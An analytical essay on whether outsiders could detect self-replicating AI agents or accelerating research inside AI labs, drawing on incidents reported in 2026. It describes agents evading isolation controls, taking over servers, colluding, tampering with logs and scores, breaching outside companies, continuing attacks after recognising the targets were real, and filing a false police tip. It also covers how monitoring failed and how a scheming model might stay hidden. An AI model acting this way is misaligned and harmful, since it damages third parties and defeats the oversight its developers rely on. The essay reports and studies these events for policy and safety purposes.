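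The main weakness of the study is its choice of targets. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no defences, a suitable GPU and login details that the agent could find. The agent also knew which machine to attack. O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues accept most of this. They think the main bottleneck would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with enough GPU memory, which they did not test. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. This is a good reason to expect the first replicators to be weak, but it does not rule them out.

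Anthropic's October tests had similar limits. An open model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials, but the devices required no password. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic expected small models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

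### Has anyone found such a population?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly verified a self-sustaining population of uncontrolled agents. In May, O'Reilly knew of no case outside a laboratory of malware using a local language model to copy itself, and in the autumn Bailey still described self-replicating models as a future development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on an evaluation their developer had set. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes sceptics who say the year's other "rogue" agents were also carrying out tasks they had been given.

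Researchers at the security company Symantec found the closest criminal example with a trap, a server that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, it captured the instructions of an agent built to hijack other people's models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent allowed to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, at its victims' expense. It could steal login details, install software that mines cryptocurrency and look for more models to hijack. Symantec thought the agent's makers meant it to sustain itself.

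Somebody built that agent and presumably collects the money, though the title of TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* suggests that it acts on its own. If its operators were arrested and it kept running, the trap would still record the same requests. To detect the change, investigators would have to trace the money and find that nobody was spending it, or that the agent was spending it on more computers.

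People can also see uncontrolled AI where there is none. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Enough false alarms would make a true report easier to dismiss.

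The lack of a verified case is only weak evidence that no small population exists. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that 1,000 agents like those in the earlier calculation had been loose for a year. If nobody had recognized any in that time, the estimate should fall to about 6 percent. For 10,000 agents, it should fall from 10 percent to below 0.1 percent. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that volunteers, not the company responsible, exposed a fleet of wandering agents on Tencent's cloud platform and warned that there were probably more, which is some reason to expect surprises.

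The test results are better evidence than the lack of reported sightings. The best open model in Palisade's study failed in two-thirds of its attempts against undefended machines whose addresses it already had, so open models are unlikely to have spent the past year supporting themselves in secret. This argument is weaker for personality replicators, which can use the best commercial models, although the companies that sell those models could read every request.

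## What did the incidents of 2026 show about who notices, and when?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into or misused other people's computer systems, and the victims were usually not the ones who noticed. None of these agents was an independent replicator, as they ran on machines that their developers or outside evaluators controlled, mostly as part of tests. But a weak replicator's victims would have seen much the same thing, so the incidents are a reasonable test of who would notice one.

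| Incident | When it happened | Who first knew that an AI agent was responsible | When it came out | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, within days, though not whose agents they were | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25 to 28 July | AISI | 4 August | 7 to 10 days |
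| False tip to Philadelphia police from Anthropic's Claude | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 9 October | 83 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | The government learned on 10 September | At least 84 days |
| Three organisations breached by Claude models | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Three companies affected by Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Confirmation about 19 September | Roughly 110 to 140 days |

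Each lag runs from the first day of the incident. The evidence for the Medicare, Gemini and AISI dates is thinner than for the others.

### A breach that the victim noticed

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got online anyway on 8 July and looked for material that would help them with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets and seemed a likely place to find such material.

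The agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live data-processing system, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The harm was modest for such a deep intrusion, although the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. At that point the company did not know which model was involved, whose system it was, or that nobody had told the agents to attack. It supposed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

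Few other victims would have got even that far. Hugging Face is an AI company, and it used its own agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one and blocked the work, so it switched to an open model. An accountancy firm hit by the same agents might not have noticed anything, and if it had, it would probably have blamed a criminal gang.

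OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 17 July, after learning of the breach, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led its security team to unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. That activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the breach, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

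The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing records, which they could do partly because each had somebody to call. If the agents had had no owner, Hugging Face would still have had its log of 17,000 events, but no company would have contacted it with the rest of the evidence.

### The alerts OpenAI already had

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal server. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw both the messages and the internet access.

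On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline and tightened its security. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again a day later.

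These agents were not discreet. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were using the message board between 7 and 13 July. But each sign of trouble had an ordinary explanation. For example, a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or realise how much the communication between agents mattered, but someone at the company had seen the board more than a month earlier.

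This suggests that labs may not recognise trouble quickly even when they hold the records. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity on its own machines, staff who understood AI and a working alert system, but it began the investigation that explained the rest only after another intrusion alert on 19 July.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

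The tests asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a made-up company's machines. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that this was a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests.

In the most serious incident, the made-up company shared its name with a real one. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web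 application.

When Anthropic notified the victims, it could reach only two of the three at first. Neither had noticed anything.

In the Mythos 5 case, an outside security system did react. The registry's automated checks removed the malicious software after about an hour, which was excellent detection. But Anthropic, not the registry, traced the software to Claude, using its own transcripts, and then told the registry's operators. Their system was built to catch malicious software, and they had no particular reason to suspect that an AI model taking a test had written it.

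Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which came to light in September. All four had occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. A fuller search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If Anthropic needed to scan that many of its own transcripts to find four break-ins, victims are unlikely to work out the cause on their own.

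### A murder tip that went to spam

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unauthorised actions, some of them on US federal, state and local government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the actions included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting round limits on access to public data. Anthropic considered them less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal effect.

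In the strangest incident, which involved the Philadelphia police, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, including one about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, it used the form on that page to claim that it had seen someone matching the suspect's description near a street named there, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was making up sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone.

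The police system marked the tip as spam and never passed it to the department's crime centre. That prevented any harm but also meant nobody asked who had sent it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, two days before the story became public in reports such as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The department called the delay unacceptable.

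Most of the other cases in the October disclosure would have been just as easy to miss. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In one case outside testing, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. At most, an administrator might have seen an odd request in a log, and would have had no reason to suspect AI.

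### When the testers were watching

AISI was much quicker. In its tests of 25 to 28 July, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent. The results were public by 4 August. That rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's far lower six runs out of 141,006, because Anthropic was counting break-ins at real organisations, and an unauthorised action can be much less serious. The total depends on what people count and how closely they look.

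The table is certainly incomplete. The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face breach that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

The table is also biased towards short lags, because it includes only incidents that somebody has already disclosed. If agents broke into a company in mid-July and the lag was 250 days, the public would not hear about it until late March 2027. The true average lag for the year's incidents is therefore probably longer than the average in the table, and some incidents may never be disclosed.

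### Where the months went

Most of the delay came before the companies knew there was anything to disclose. The public learned of the false police tip 83 days after it was submitted. Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and another 9 to tell the police, and the story came out 2 days later. For the earliest of the company's three break-ins, discovery took between 85 and 114 days and disclosure took another 6.

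A duty to notify victims, such as the one the White House announced on 9 October, can shorten only the last part of such a lag. In the police case, immediate notification would have saved at most 11 days. Reading transcripts while the tests ran would have saved far more time. In the case of OpenAI's earlier warnings, people there had seen the activity but did not grasp or convey its importance, so a rule about who must be told of an alert and who may decide to continue would have helped more than extra monitoring.

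Disclosures led to other disclosures, which is one point in favour of the idea of a useful warning. Hugging Face's public account helped OpenAI connect its own agents to the breach, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered break-ins that had been secret since the spring. So a population of agents might not need to be noticed often to serve as a warning, because a single case that investigators understood could prompt many organisations to recheck their logs.

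But Anthropic could search its logs because the models were running under its supervision. An agent running its own copy of an open model on a stolen computer would leave no transcript with any developer. A personality replicator would leave transcripts with the company that sells it access to a model, but they would be mixed in with those of an enormous number of ordinary customers. Developers found most of the incidents in their own records, so agents that no developer is watching would probably go unnoticed for longer than the lags in the table. A lasting population of agents would give people more chances to notice than a few stray test runs did, which could make up for some of the difference.

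### Were the agents "rogue"?

Some people object to calling any of these agents rogue, because the word suggests a machine that has turned against its makers, whereas these agents were trying to do well on a test. OpenAI described its models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

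For Anthropic's incidents, this objection is right up to a point. An actor who has been told that every window on a film set is made of sugar is not a vandal for smashing a real one, and a false belief similarly explains how the attacks began. But it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and it kept attacking. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The unreleased research model also worked out that its target was real, but it stopped.

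The objection is weaker for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline, and Greenblatt describes agents working together for days to trick the test's scoring system, including attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The agents may well have been optimizing only for a high score. Even so, OpenAI lost control of them, because for nine days after the attack began it did not know that they had broken into another company and could not have called them off.

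An agent's intent still matters for predicting what it will do next. An agent seeking a test score may stop once it has the score or the test ends, while one trying to keep itself running has a reason to continue and to hide.

Calling the agents "rogue" also obscures whether anybody could stop them. OpenAI began shutting down the tests soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Nobody could shut down a population of replicators spread over other people's computers in this way. "Unauthorised" is a better word for what happened in 2026, because the agents were out of control for a while but always had an owner who could shut them down.

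It is still unclear how seriously to take the breach, but one of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

### What reached outsiders, and what did not

The incidents showed that activity inside a lab can give outsiders some sign of it, which refutes the strongest version of premise 3. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. The public found out about it, and got some idea of what it could do, because it had attacked another company. Without the breach, OpenAI would have had much less reason to describe it.

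But the agents were exposed because they touched other people's systems, and their ability alone would not have exposed them. Between 26 June and 5 July, agents took over a server inside OpenAI, exchanged commands and credentials on it, and made it crash. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's maker on 6 July, but such a report need not reveal that AI agents had been exploiting the flaw, and the public still did not know about the incident.

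Agents doing AI research would have even less need to access outside systems, because the code, chips and experimental results they work with are already on the lab's own network. They could double the speed of the lab's research without sending a request to another company's server, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not occur. A scheming model would also have good reason to avoid causing such an incident.

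The labs are also closing off the route by which outsiders learned of these incidents. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it has also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a human. These measures are worth having, and earlier ones might have protected several of the year's victims. But the alert goes to someone at Anthropic, so if the new controls work, the next attempt to break out may be known only to the company whose model made it. Christiano worried about this side effect of catching small failures early.

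## What can outsiders learn about capability gains inside a lab?

If agents speed up research without leaving their lab's own computers, there is no break-in to alert outsiders. Outsiders can still learn from the figures a lab publishes, the products it releases, the chips it buys, employees who sometimes talk, and the reports that a few laws require it to make to governments. Several of these sources gave some hint in 2026 that progress was speeding up, but the best evidence came from a team that a lab had invited in.

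### What METR found at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The company shared data on its training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

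The estimate relies heavily on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that from October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison, and that the index covers tasks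 with answers that are easy to check.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI contributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. By this calculation, METR's central estimate is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, but the estimate is uncertain enough that AI could easily have doubled the pace.

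The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. From her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

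Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where its conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers still have to trust its judgement. METR takes no payment from labs, although they give it model access and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

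Even so, we can use the assessment to test whether the other signs would have let an outsider tell if a leading lab's pace of improvement had roughly doubled in a year.

### The figures labs choose to publish

Someone who read everything Anthropic published would have had a fair idea by autumn of how much AI R&D was accelerating. Mowshowitz recounts the sequence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In September, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. The document for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

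Earlier publications were less helpful. KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. METR (2026) had also criticised the company's February report, which relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

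In September, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. At level 0, AI plays no part, and at level 5, it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

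Anthropic's own Claude models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If they overrated Claude's contribution, the result would be too high, and nobody outside the company can currently check it. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and thinks other labs could produce the same measure and have third parties validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

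Even a perfect rating would not show how fast a lab is improving its models. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26 percent of the time needed to improve a model, and Claude now does them instantly. If nothing else changed, the whole process would take 74 percent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. But if AI also made the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, the whole process would be about twice as fast. The index would be 26 percent in both cases.

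In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the same arithmetic would limit the overall gain. If half of the process became 12 times as fast while the other half still waited for chips and experiments, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

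Other published figures have similar gaps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026, but a lab can produce more code without its models improving any faster. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents' total working hours at Anthropic overtook those of its human staff in March. That figure measures how much the agents were used, but it doesn't show whether those hours were productive.

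OpenAI's main claim, announced on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), is that by its own measurements it has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still choose what to research. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Human interns also need help, so this doesn't refute the claim, but the word "automated" seems generous. The announcement also gives no figure like METR's for how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

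Both companies have reasons to overstate or understate such numbers. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. But it also had a reason to report a smaller acceleration, because regulators and its own safety policy could require expensive precautions if the acceleration were large. Outsiders will find it hard to guess which incentive had more influence on a given document.

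### What products and papers reveal

In 2025, most researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought labs' best internal models were only one release ahead of public models. Companies needed investors to believe they were winning, so hiding a better model would be costly. "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it," said Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that makes training data for automating software engineering. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research expected this to change once internal systems produced most of the progress, because a lab might then gain more by keeping its best model to itself.

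METR's assessment covers three recent unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October 2026. Labs need time to test a model before selling it, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was hoarding them. But according to Mowshowitz, an outsider looking only at released models could reasonably have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed, which the unreleased models ruled out.

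Test scores for released products can also understate progress, because the tests run out of hard questions. METR could estimate only that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. A model twice as capable might have received much the same score. Anthropic also points out that public benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the development of other models.

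Outsiders learned of OpenAI's gains in mathematics, for example, when the company chose to show them. On 6 October, OpenAI (2026) published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from work by the same model. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors.

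Mathematicians can now examine 722 manuscripts as evidence about a system they can't use, which is far better than relying on a press release. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and it could have disclosed nothing for another year. The manuscripts also cover only mathematics. A model that proves theorems well may be good at AI research too, but someone would have to test that separately.

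Outsiders who have tested AI research directly are less impressed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

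These are good reasons not to equate faster engineering with the ability to replace a research team, but they are weaker evidence against acceleration itself. There were only two case studies, and they used models that the public could already buy. People also still direct the work at Anthropic, so agents with poor research judgement could speed it up considerably if their supervisors discarded the bad ideas. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar summary of METR's view, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that progress could accelerate further.

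### Chips, power and money

Labs have trouble hiding their data centres and spending. Journalists can photograph a new data centre, utilities know how much electricity it draws, and companies that sell shares have to publish accounts. Outsiders could use Anthropic's filing, for example, to estimate its spending on research computing to within about a billion dollars.

None of this would have revealed the doubling. Faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so someone with an exact count of Anthropic's chips could still have missed it. Suppose two labs have 100,000 identical chips each, and one finds a training method that needs half as much computing power. That lab would pull ahead, but both labs' electricity bills would stay the same. An electricity meter also can't show whether a chip is running an experiment or answering a customer.

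Physical inputs are more useful for estimating an upper limit on capability gains. Erdil doubts that automating research effort would drive enormous progress by itself, because labs also need chips for experiments. Davidson called limited compute the strongest objection to an explosion of progress in software alone. If compute does limit progress, governments that know how many chips a lab has can at least rule out the most extreme gains. But Davidson also worries that capable AI would find ways to get more from the same hardware, which would make the limit much higher than it appeared.

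### What employees tell people

Lab employees know more than any outside analyst, and in 2026 many were openly worried. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of Western labs, including co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

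Signed warnings from lab employees are real evidence and hard to overlook, but they contain few facts that an outsider can check. A signature shows that an engineer is worried, but not whether the lab's pace has risen by 10% or tripled. The best-informed employees may also say little, because they have confidentiality agreements, shares and colleagues to consider. People often discount these warnings, too, because the industry benefits when its products sound powerful.

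METR's finding surprised even people who study AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz found the surprise odd because the labs and people inside them had already been saying much the same, and he is right that there were signs. But if people who study AI underestimated the acceleration despite those signs, most legislators were unlikely to do better. This is the best evidence for the moderate form of premise 3, that gains inside a lab give outsiders no sign comparable to a wave of crime.

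### How old the news can get

Even an honest report goes out of date. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in the *t* months after a report. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. The table shows how much growth outsiders could be unaware of just before the next report, at that rate and at a hypothetical rate of one doubling a month.

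| Interval between reports | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 2-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | About 4,100-fold |

An eightfold change would take a system from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a person two working days, and a 4,100-fold change would take it to tasks of about four working years. Nobody has measured progress nearly that fast, and a task eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. But the comparison shows why a reporting schedule that works well today could fail badly later. Even if the doubling time fell only from four months to two, task length could grow 64-fold between annual reports and about 2.8-fold between quarterly ones.

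A report's findings age while it is being prepared. METR published its review of the models as of 15 July on 5 November, nearly four months later. If capability doubles every four months, the best internal system could have become about 1.9 times as capable in that time. METR published its other assessment a week after the work ended, which is very quick for 11 weeks of research.

A better rule might tie reports to capability gains instead of fixed dates. For example, a lab could have to report each time its best internal model doubled the length of task it could complete. That would produce three reports a year at today's rate and twelve if progress became four times as fast. Outsiders would never be more than one doubling behind, plus any progress made while the lab wrote the report. The weakness is that the lab would have to measure its models often and honestly, with tests hard enough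 to show further gains.

### What the law requires

Among the laws passed before the July incidents, California's SB 53 probably does the most to cover models that never leave the lab. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A large developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

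The law requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

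These summaries give a government information from inside a lab, but they only have to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab that had doubled its pace but sincerely judged the danger to be low might tell the state little about how fast it was moving. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not see them.

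SB 53 requires faster reports of "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Finding a better way to train models does not count as an incident, however large the gain.

The law also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who works on training and just thinks the public should know that research has become twice as fast would probably not be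 protected.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks describing how they will test for dangerous abilities, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so outsiders learned nothing from it in 2026.

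The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with their binding duties under the AI Act. Zhang and colleagues describe two provisions that could reveal capability gains before they appear in a product. Developers who follow the code must define tiers of capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass the highest. They must also set trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, based for example on how much computing power was used to train it. The shortest deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days, for severe disruption of critical infrastructure. But developers only have to establish the framework for these tiers and trigger points before they put a model on the market, so it is somewhat unclear whether they need one for a model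 they never intend to sell.

Some of that doubt comes from the word "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. A regulator willing to read the laws broadly might have more power than it has used. But a company would have good reason to argue for the narrow reading, and several generations of models could be developed before a court ruled.

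None of these laws requires a lab to tell the public how quickly its internal models are improving. Legislators have since proposed audits of self-improvement, but the laws enacted before July would have let Anthropic withhold METR's headline number.

### Proposals for looking inside

Stix and colleagues want labs to make a separate safety case for deploying a model internally. Before staff use a powerful model, the lab would test it for scheming and decide who may use it, for what, and with which permissions. One new body would supervise these decisions and another would handle daily monitoring. The lab would write a system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with cleared employees and relevant government agencies. It would also agree on emergency plans with the government. In return, the government might help the company get energy and better security.

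Much of this is borrowed from industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where rules on oversight and access apply before anything reaches a customer. SB 53 has since made part of the first proposal compulsory for large developers by requiring their frameworks to cover internal use. The proposed system cards for governments would go much further than SB 53's summaries.

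Clymer and colleagues propose that governments test internal models continuously and interview or survey technical staff. When they wrote in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes had no mechanism for tracking models that labs used only for their own research. Under their definition, agents have automated most research when the lab would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Governments could ask managers about this in a survey, although METR's experience with staff surveys suggests treating the answers with care.

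In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators from other organisations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic plans to give the evaluators access to systems and data comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measures. METR's 11-week study began before this pledge and is separate from it.

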